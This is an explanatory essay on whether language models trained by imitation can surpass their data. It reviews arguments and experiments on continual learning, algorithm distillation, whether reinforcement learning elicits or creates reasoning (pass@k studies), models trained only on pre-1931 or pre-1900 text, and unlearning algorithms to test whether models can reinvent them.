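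The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose two diseases are equally common and each has its own drug. Doctors who have seen a scan prescribe the right drug 99% of the time, but the record omits the scan. Patients improve 80% of the time on the right drug and 20% of the time on the wrong one. A model without the scan picks drug A at random, and the patient doesn't improve. The chance that the patient has disease A should now be 20%. If the model treats its own prescription as a doctor's, it puts the chance at 96% and will probably prescribe A again. If drug A fails again, the model's estimate rises to 99.8%, because it counts each of its own prescriptions as another doctor's opinion.

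Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as causal interventions, so that the effects of an action count as evidence about the world but the model's choice of the action does not. In the box example, the model would still put the chance of a prize at one half, and if it found a frog in one box, it would predict that the prize is in the other.

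Making this correction requires knowing which events caused which, and that can't always be determined from the record alone. Ortega and colleagues show that training can also teach the distinction, by using a different error signal for the model's own actions. The problem disappears if the model can see everything relevant that the expert saw, and is smaller if the observations are rich enough to reveal the missing fact.

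Text often leaves out what its author saw. A travel writer who reports that a museum was closed probably went there. A base model can produce the same sentence without any information about the museum and then continue as if somebody had checked. More text of the same kind would not fix this, because when a travel writer writes that sentence, it is good evidence that the museum was closed.

### Byrnes's argument about continuing to learn

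People also learn from the results of their actions. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability by default. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless developers add some form of memory.

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitating a system that has it. His main example is a deep Q network, a neural network that learns to play Atari games by estimating how many points each move will lead to. It starts with random weights, and a learning rule keeps changing them based on the results of its moves.

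Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the moves such a network makes while learning the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play by repeatedly choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Byrnes thinks it would not go on improving for another ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data, even with a context window long enough to hold all the moves.

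He accepts that an ideal imitator would succeed. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer can carry out, considers every program that could have produced the data. One of these is the deep Q network with its learning rule, so the ideal imitator would eventually find it and could keep running it. But a transformer can only compute what some setting of its weights allows, and training at best finds the setting that comes closest. The deep Q network improved through a long series of weight changes, each building on the ones before. The transformer would have to reproduce the effects of those changes in its activations while its own weights stayed the same.

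Byrnes draws the same distinction for people. A model can write like someone who knows no category theory, or like someone who has studied it for a month. He doubts that it can reproduce that month of learning in a way that would also work for people who spend years building a field absent from its training data.

He does not conclude from this argument that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence, and he leaves open how much today's models owe to imitation rather than RL. He accepts that a model can imitate a few learning steps within its context, so future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, but not in a century. He also expects someone to invent a system that keeps learning by changing its weights through a learning rule of its own. In his terms, that system's progress would not come from imitation.

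### Learning from context

Critics answer that a model can learn a good deal without changing its weights. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and all biases start out equally likely. After 7 heads in 8 tosses, an ideal predictor gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads. It needs to store only two counts, yet its predictions improve as the tosses continue. The transformers in Shai and colleagues' experiments did something similar when they updated their estimates of a hidden source.

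A network with frozen weights can carry out a simple learning rule from beginning to end. In an informal test, one critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among several slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning sensibly up to step 100. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Byrnes's claim, but the network only has to track how often it tried each machine and what it won, while a deep Q network has to learn a whole strategy for playing a game.

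Byrnes answers the comparison with ideal inference by arguing that inference can only choose among hypotheses the system can represent. A predictor that can represent only biased coins will quickly work out the bias of a new coin, but if the tosses follow the digits of pi, it will keep estimating a bias however many tosses it sees.

Another critic thought the argument was about transformers, not imitation. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many successive learning steps it can carry out in one pass, however it was trained. A recurrent network, which carries a state forward from step to step, has no such limit. Byrnes agrees that a large enough state could in principle act as another network's weights, but he doubts that training would ever find such a solution.

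Chain of thought also avoids this limit, because the model can build on its own notes. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it must already understand matrices, but it would have to make sense of both from scratch in every pass. Its own notes would be no easier for it to understand than the textbooks.

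The critic replied that a model's notes need not be like textbooks, because the model could explain a new idea in terms it already knows. Its early layers could then quickly turn the explanation into something later steps can use. RL could reward the model for writing explanations that help it. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and was unsure whether pretraining alone would produce the skill.

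This reply seems right about what is possible in principle. Whether it works in practice depends partly on how much the notes can hold. If each token is chosen from about 100,000 possibilities, 10,000 tokens of notes can hold at most about 170,000 bits, while a network with a million 16-bit weights stores 16 million. A good summary may need only a small fraction of those 16 million bits, just as a few pages can teach a skilled programmer a new language. It is less clear that any summary could teach the language to someone who had never programmed.

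Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so he relied on indirect evidence. He noted that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worse on unusual private code than on familiar kinds of work. Both facts fit his view, but also the weaker view that learning from context works but is less efficient than training.

Byrnes's argument also risks becoming hard to refute. Another critic observed that, ten years earlier, the same reasoning might have ruled out a model that could find its way around an unfamiliar codebase over a day's work. Byrnes answered that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do this without learning anything new. That may be true, but if every success is treated as a new combination of old knowledge, no success on an ordinary task can count against his argument. A fair test would have to keep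 the underlying concepts out of the training data, not just the particular problem. GPT-3's improvement on multiplication after a few solved examples would not meet that standard, because its training text contained so much arithmetic.

### Algorithm distillation

Algorithm distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), is the most direct attempt to use imitation to teach a model to learn. They ran an RL algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded each learning history, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of that history covering several attempts. Because the algorithm improves over each history, an accurately predicted next action tends to be slightly better than the play in the context.

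The paper reports that the transformer kept improving with its weights frozen, even on tasks that rarely gave rewards and tasks that showed the player only raw images. The transformer also needed less experience than the RL algorithm whose histories it had learned from.

Byrnes calls the paper misleading, because the transformer may have learned the tasks rather than how to learn. The late parts of the histories show good play, so if a new task closely resembles the old ones, the transformer only has to find out which variation it faces. For example, if there are 64 possible hiding places and the transformer knows how to reach each of them, six well-chosen yes-or-no observations can identify the right one. The transformer would then improve much faster than the original algorithm, which had to discover everything by trial and error, so its speed does not show that it has learned a general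 method of improvement.

Byrnes suggests a better test. Researchers could train the transformer only on histories that end well before the RL algorithm reaches its best play, then see whether the transformer goes on to surpass everything in them. He looked for such a result in several papers on this method and found none. In one paper, none of four learning curves showed the transformer doing better than the RL algorithm's play in its context.

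A defender of the method pointed to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a transformer was trained on one task, with its inputs and actions scrambled in many ways, and tested on quite different tasks. One chart showed the transformer performing far better than the RL algorithm it had learned from, but the chart covered only about 30 of the algorithm's attempts, and the training data had probably included later and better ones. The defender agreed that the chart did not show the transformer surpassing the algorithm, but still thought the results on other tasks might.

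The same defender cited OmniRL, a similar system trained on many randomly generated decision problems. According to the defender, OmniRL improves with experience on standard tasks it never trained on, but it does not beat a good RL agent trained on the task itself, and it can only handle tasks with a limited set of distinct situations and actions. If this is accurate, OmniRL has learned something more general than a list of solutions, but it is still far from the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind.

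### Writing new information into the weights

Other researchers are trying to change the weights after deployment. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of additional weights for a language model. The document then no longer has to stay in the context. Developers can also fine-tune a model from time to time on its own successful work, so that what it worked out in context becomes part of its weights.

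Byrnes does not count quick updates like Doc-to-LoRA as full continual learning, because he is asking whether a system can build new concepts on earlier new ones for years, not whether it can store a document. One critic suggested that a system like Doc-to-LoRA might do this too with much larger sets of additional weights. A network that writes weights could even learn to write them from examples of thousands of other networks being trained, which would be a fairly literal imitation of a learning process. Nobody in the discussion cited an experiment that had tried this.

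Repeated fine-tuning would meet Byrnes's definition because its learning rule keeps changing the weights, but he doubts that a group of language models could invent useful new concepts this way without outside help. Developers still need ways to turn a model's experience into useful training examples and to keep new training from damaging its existing abilities.

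## Does a text predictor use everything it has learned?

A base model may never show a capacity that it holds in its weights, because what people are likely to write next may be false, or much worse than the best answer. Suppose a model has learned enough medicine to tell that a popular health claim is wrong, but 70% of the people who write a certain opening go on to repeat the claim. The loss is lowest when the model gives the claim a probability of 70%. Its medical knowledge lowers the loss only if it helps to predict who will repeat the claim.

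### Asking for an answer nobody has written

A base model that had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease would still get a lower loss by continuing "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" the way human writers do. Most people who write such sentences are selling supplements, writing fiction or explaining that there is no cure, and the model would have learned that they don't have one. This is a problem for some advocates of larger pretraining runs, who hoped to get discoveries by giving a huge base model the start of the right document to continue.

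Framing the prompt as a medical textbook from 2050 doesn't remove the problem, because the training data contains no real textbooks from 2050. Texts with such headings come from novelists and from people experimenting with prompts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers doesn't remove the problem either, because the model then predicts what a helpful answerer would write, and the answerers in its examples say that no cure is known.

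Suppose the model gives the real cure a probability of one in a trillion after the opening words of the prompt. To raise that probability to 50%, the rest of the prompt has to increase the odds a trillionfold, which takes about 40 bits of evidence. A user could supply that evidence by naming the right protein and the right kind of molecule, but would then have already made much of the discovery.

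Training a model to predict text better might make some of its answers worse. Children who have learned the rule for the past tense say "goed" until they notice that everyone else says "went". Similarly, a half-trained model might apply a sound method to a question that most writers get wrong, and further training would teach it their mistake. This is a conjecture, and the model need not lose the method. If the method also helps to predict textbooks, training will keep it in the weights and teach the model where people don't use it.

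The argument is therefore about a model's output and doesn't settle what its weights contain. It also assumes that the user samples from the model's predicted probabilities. Always choosing the most probable move instead can produce better play than that of the players in the data, as it did with the chess models.

### Text that records the world

Suppose a text reads "At an altitude of 3,000 metres, we measured the boiling point of water as". The likely continuation is about 90 °C, which is also the true value, because the author copied the number from a thermometer. Except where there are misprints or faulty instruments, a model that predicts such text better is also more accurate about the world.

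The context determines which of a model's capacities help:

| Text so far | What helps to predict the rest |
|---|---|
| Methods section of an experiment | How the experiment would turn out, and which results get published |
| Problem in an answer key | The correct method |
| Problem in a weak pupil's homework | The correct method and the pupil's usual mistakes |
| Argument on a forum | What people with that opinion say |
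| Advertisement for a miracle cure | What sellers claim |

A better way to ask about Alzheimer's disease would be to write the methods section of a clinical trial for a particular compound and let the model predict the results. The model would need its medical knowledge to predict them well. A user could repeat this for a thousand compounds and compare the predictions, but would still have to think of the right compound. The predictions would also be too optimistic if failed trials are less likely to be published.

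### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano's comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes two ways a model might reach a good answer. It might work something out about the world to predict what a person will write. Or it might predict a person's reasoning step by step and reach the answer by following those steps. In that case, the steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there.

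He proposed a test that uses news stories and prompts the model to predict either how a story turns out or the step-by-step reasoning of a person working out what will happen next. If the second prompt gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

Christiano expected mixed results. A direct prediction can use tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought that imitating human steps was generally more useful for economically valuable work. A near-perfect predictor would gain nothing from the human steps except the tiny amount of extra computation they allow. He expected AI to transform the world long before models became that accurate, so he still considered the question empirical.

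Better forecasts on this test could come from extra computation rather than from the human method, because written reasoning also gives the model more passes through its layers. One could check this by having the model continue the reasoning of good and bad forecasters at equal length. If the good forecasters' reasoning led to much better predictions, the content of the steps would matter as well as their number.

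If much of a model's ability depends on writing out steps as people do, a base model will often leave that ability unused. Journalists rarely print their reasoning before they report an outcome, so a model that continues a news story is unlikely to write any. In the parity experiments, RL made models write out steps that they could already produce but had usually skipped. Researchers disagree about whether RL ever does more than this.

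### Counting attempts

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. Researchers average scores like pass@256 over many problems to estimate how many a model can solve, even if only rarely.

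RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves one problem in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 40%. But the base model has the higher pass@k from about 35 attempts onwards, and its pass@256 is 99%, compared with 50% for the RL model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with RL straight after pretraining. The reward depended on whether a program judged the final answer correct. The RL versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook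 them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made correct reasoning more frequent but did not add new kinds of reasoning. As evidence, they show that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked only two problems.

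They found a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation is next-token prediction on better text, so in this case imitation added abilities that RL had not.

The way RL works helps to explain its limits. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the optimiser compares each attempt's reward r with the group:

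advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in 1,000, every attempt fails in more than 99% of groups.

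Training can also eliminate rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one wrong way of answering and one rare correct way. With a limited number of attempts, training can settle on the wrong way before the model ever produces the correct one. The paper therefore predicts that the losses will be concentrated on problems the base model could only just solve.

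### A correct answer can be a guess

Answers in the American competition AIME, one of the tests Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Success when many attempts are allowed may therefore be no evidence of mathematical ability.

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check for lucky guesses. On a test of school mathematics, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

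*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version on five mathematics tests, and had another language model check each solution several times. The RL model still scored highly when a solution counted only if every check found its reasoning correct, and the paper argues that ordinary pass@k had hidden this advantage. The automatic checks cover far more solutions than Yue and colleagues could read, but the checker has only 8 billion parameters and may misjudge difficult mathematics.

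Even a correctly reasoned solution may be of little use if it appears once in 500 attempts. A programmer can run 500 programs against a set of tests and keep the one that passes, but someone who asks for medical advice has no such test and would have to know the right answer already to pick it out. If RL raises the success rate from 0.2% to 90%, that person gets an answer that is usually right, even if the base model could already produce it.

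### Choosing between known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, constructed a case in which a model clearly had a capacity but wasn't using it well. They made up problems in an arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a given number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards is the natural method for the first kind, and working backwards for the second, but either can in principle solve both.

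The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on solutions that used only the forward method, only the backward method, or one of the two at random. All the copies got about 80% right on problems with two to five operations. The researchers then trained each copy with RL on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%, while the copies trained on both methods reached at least 95%.

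Most of that improvement came from learning which method suited which problem. RL also made the models more accurate at carrying out the methods, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. Before RL, the copies with both methods were no more accurate than the others, so their scores did not indicate how much they could improve.

### Building new procedures from old skills

Other experiments suggest that RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of characters, then used RL to train it to apply one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results. In a post about the experiments, Yuan and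 colleagues argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do reasonably well.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how much this depends on the starting point. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 47210 becomes 72104. The other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 47210 becomes 77210. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. Qu then gave every copy the same RL training on problems that required two to four operations. The percentages solved in one attempt, before and after RL, were:

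| Worked combinations seen before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without any worked combinations, none of the models solved any test problem in 64 attempts, and RL helped only Gemma. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, which apparently gave RL enough successes to reinforce. A model can therefore know every part of a solution and still learn nothing from RL if it never puts the parts together.

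Skills in natural mathematics may be harder to combine in this way. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. By contrast, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the number game Countdown could solve longer problems and build expressions with structures absent from training. The models still had trouble with some structures, even at a fixed depth.

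In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed an experiment in which they could check every step of a model's reasoning. They pretrained a transformer on single replacements in strings of letters, such as "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the format and the last letter, not on whether the steps were valid. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solution in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

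The model had learned to combine replacements. It went straight from "bae" to "a", a step that never appeared in pretraining, instead of changing "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers also trained another copy by next-token prediction on its own successful attempts. That copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that it imitated everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes, while RL also made steps that were common in failed attempts less likely.

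This is strong evidence that RL can produce procedures that are practically absent from a model's earlier output. But the hardest problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit into 256 tokens. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved them one replacement at a time, so RL may have taught it a more compact method rather than enabled it to solve a new class of problems. In a further test, on simplifying logic circuits, RL enabled the language model Qwen3-4B to find, within 16 attempts, compact solutions that it had rarely found within 1,024. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

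### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from what happens between pretraining and RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a one-billion-parameter model at various points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on written solutions, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

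Bansal and colleagues conclude too broadly that RL narrows what a model can solve only when it follows such fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue's base models often needed more attempts than that to overtake the RL-trained ones. RL failed in some runs at the earliest stages of pretraining, and the reported scores leave those runs out.

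Cai and colleagues find problems that a model rarely or never solves, and fine-tune it on a few solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of RL. They report that this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The gain shows that a model can move past its earlier limits with very little help, but not that RL did this alone, because the teacher's solutions contained new information.

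### Unused or newly created?

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) holds that later training cannot bring out a capability that a model didn't acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples was enough to match the performance of an early OpenAI reasoning model. So few examples probably brought out abilities the model already had, but this doesn't show that longer training on other tasks could never add new ones. AlphaZero, for example, learned to beat human experts at Go through reinforcement learning without pretraining.

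Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more practical distinction. Training elicits a capability if it increases the frequency of behaviour the model could already produce within a feasible number of attempts, and creates one if it makes new behaviour achievable within that number. The boundary depends on how many attempts count as feasible, since a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

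A large jump in scores doesn't show which of these happened. RL often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million rises to about 2% if β is 0.1, but to 99.8% if β is 0.05. The model appears to acquire the skill suddenly, although training has only changed the probabilities of answers it could already give. In practice, the model also has to produce the rare answer during training before RL can reward it.

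Researchers can learn more by testing the model before RL. They can give it a few solved examples, sample about as many attempts as RL will use, and check the reasoning in the successful ones. Qu also suggests giving the model the first steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it usually can, its main difficulty may be starting the solution. Testing each part of the skill separately also helps, but failing such a test is only weak evidence that the model lacks that part. Some of Qu's models almost never added 3 to a digit correctly when asked to do only that, but did so within some longer solutions.

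Suppose a base model gets 347 × 682 right, with valid working, in 30 of 100 attempts before RL and 99 of 100 after. Pretraining had taught it to multiply, and RL made it do so reliably. Suppose instead that the base model has learned the single-digit products and can add, but never produces a valid method for multiplying three-digit numbers in 10,000 attempts. If after RL it can multiply three-digit numbers, as well as numbers longer than any it trained on, then RL has created a procedure from skills learned in pretraining. If the training included a teacher's worked solutions, researchers would have to repeat the training without them before crediting RL with the procedure.

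## Can a model trained on old text reach later discoveries?

Researchers can tell whether a model has worked something out for itself only if they know the answer wasn't in its training data. Modern models are trained on physics textbooks, so one that derives general relativity may only be repeating a derivation. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to act as though it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably solve this problem. A model playing a physicist of 1911 might avoid every later term but still draw on later texts to identify which of that year's puzzles would turn out to matter.

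A cleaner test is to train a model from scratch on text that stops at a known date, then ask it for something people discovered later. If the training text contains no trace of the discovery, a right answer has to come from the prompt and what the model learned from older text.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

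General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein reached it. In 1907, two years after special relativity, Einstein had what he called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity. He did not realise until 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he worked on with his friend Marcel Grossmann. By 1913 they had nearly found the final equations, but they gave them up because Grossmann wrongly concluded that the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to return to them.

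A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore start from one of the theory's main physical ideas but would still have to find the geometry and the equations. A model with a 1904 cutoff would have to find special relativity as well. Einstein published in German, so a model trained only on English text might never have seen his idea.

The result also depends on the prompt. A base model trained on text up to 1911 predicts what people would have written in 1911, and few of them doubted Newton's theory of gravity. Asking the model for a theory that treats gravity as geometry would give away much of the answer. Researchers could instead sample thousands of answers, but they would need a way to pick out the right one without using what they know now.

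Mercury's orbit provides such a check. Its closest point to the Sun moves about 43 seconds of arc per century further than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers knew of the discrepancy long before 1911. Researchers could check whether each theory a model proposes predicts that figure, as Einstein did with his own in November 1915.

### talkie-1930

When it was released, talkie-1930 was the largest model with a historical cutoff that its developers knew of. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

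For comparison, the researchers trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation on modern web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. The old-text model did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 eliminated about half of that gap.

Poor transcription may explain some of the rest. All the old text came from scanned paper, and the software that transcribed the scans made many errors. In a controlled experiment, models trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the test.

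Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could learn something new to them. They gave a series of these models, each paired with a modern one, a standard set of Python problems and measured pass@100. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so the old-text models had to learn Python from a few example programs in the prompt.

The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it, and did so by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

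Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. A model that copied the encoder and changed a symbol at random would have many chances to write the same program in 100 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if the model could also invert functions that need more than one change, each in the right place.

The Python test is the closest anyone has come to Steven Byrnes's proposed experiment, in which a model learns linear algebra entirely from textbooks in its context. Byrnes would expect a model to copy and adjust the examples but do little more. The results so far fit his prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models were small and saw only a few examples. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie-1930 took about 2 × 10²² operations. Older base models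 trained with half as much computation were only beginning to score above chance on multiple-choice exams.

### How surprising was the future?

Levine and colleagues also measured how well the model anticipated historical events by calculating its loss, in bits per byte of text, on each of nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

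A rising loss has several possible causes. Later descriptions contain names and words that didn't exist in 1930, and a model would assign these a low probability even if it had predicted the event. Some events also depended on accidents that couldn't be predicted from any text written before 1931, so the entropy floor is higher for them. A better test of foresight would pair each description with a false one in similar words, such as the same treaty with a different outcome, and check whether the model assigns the true one a higher probability.

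Later information also leaked into the training text, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers filtered out documents containing telltale phrases, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still give 1933 as the year Franklin Roosevelt became president and name some of the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. This leakage may partly explain why the loss rose most for events well after the cutoff.

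If a model like this one proposed a later invention, such as photocopying, which Chester Carlson patented in 1942, researchers would first have to search its training text for traces of the idea. Such leakage is less of a problem when the model fails, since a model that had seen hints of an invention and still couldn't produce it would probably do no better without them.

The chat version of talkie-1930 is less suitable for such tests than the base model. Its developers used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the bulleted style of modern web articles.

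Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the best models of 2026, and it isn't clear where much more old text would come from.

### Physics before 1900 and 1905

Smaller models have earlier cutoffs that suit them to tests in physics. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, and its base model learned from 22 billion tokens. Its developers then trained it further on old physics texts and used RL to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay, the spectrum of hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

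According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. That score is weak evidence of discovery. The developers chose observations that they knew had overturned the old physics, whereas a physicist of 1899 had to pick them out from many oddities that turned out to be mistakes or minor effects. RL can add more hindsight, because whoever designs the reward already knows which explanations were right. The standard base model was also trained on some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a separate series that starts from a stricter base model for that reason.

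A related model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Its training data includes early work by Max Planck and Hendrik Lorentz but stops just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and the photon. It would be a natural model to test on special relativity, but its developers have published no physics results with it, only its loss on held-out text (0.787 bits per byte).

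### Making a model forget an algorithm

Training a strong model on old text is expensive, and there may not be enough old text. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make modern models forget one algorithm at a time, which is called unlearning.

The researchers used RL to do it. The model answered questions about the target algorithm, and another language model scored each answer 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. At first the answers typically scored 0, which gave RL nothing to reinforce, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of refusing to answer before starting RL. They also kept training it on other code and mathematics to preserve its general ability.

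The model then had to solve a programming problem that required the forgotten algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes through a network, the researchers asked it to invent a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. The model could run code, and a submission counted only if it passed all the tests within a time limit. If a submission failed, a second copy of the model diagnosed the error. The researchers ran 128 trials for each of 20 algorithms, with no hint, a general hint, and a step-by-step description in words.

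Without hints, Gemma-4-12B succeeded in 35.2% of trials on average, Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 30.1% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 6.6%. None of the three ever recovered nine of the algorithms. These are some of the results, in per cent of trials:

| Algorithm | What it does | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
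| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes from one point | 55.5 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclid | Finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | 37.5 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Prim | Finds the cheapest links that connect a network | 0.0 | 3.1 | 93.8 |
| Moore vote | Finds the majority item in one pass through a list | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 |
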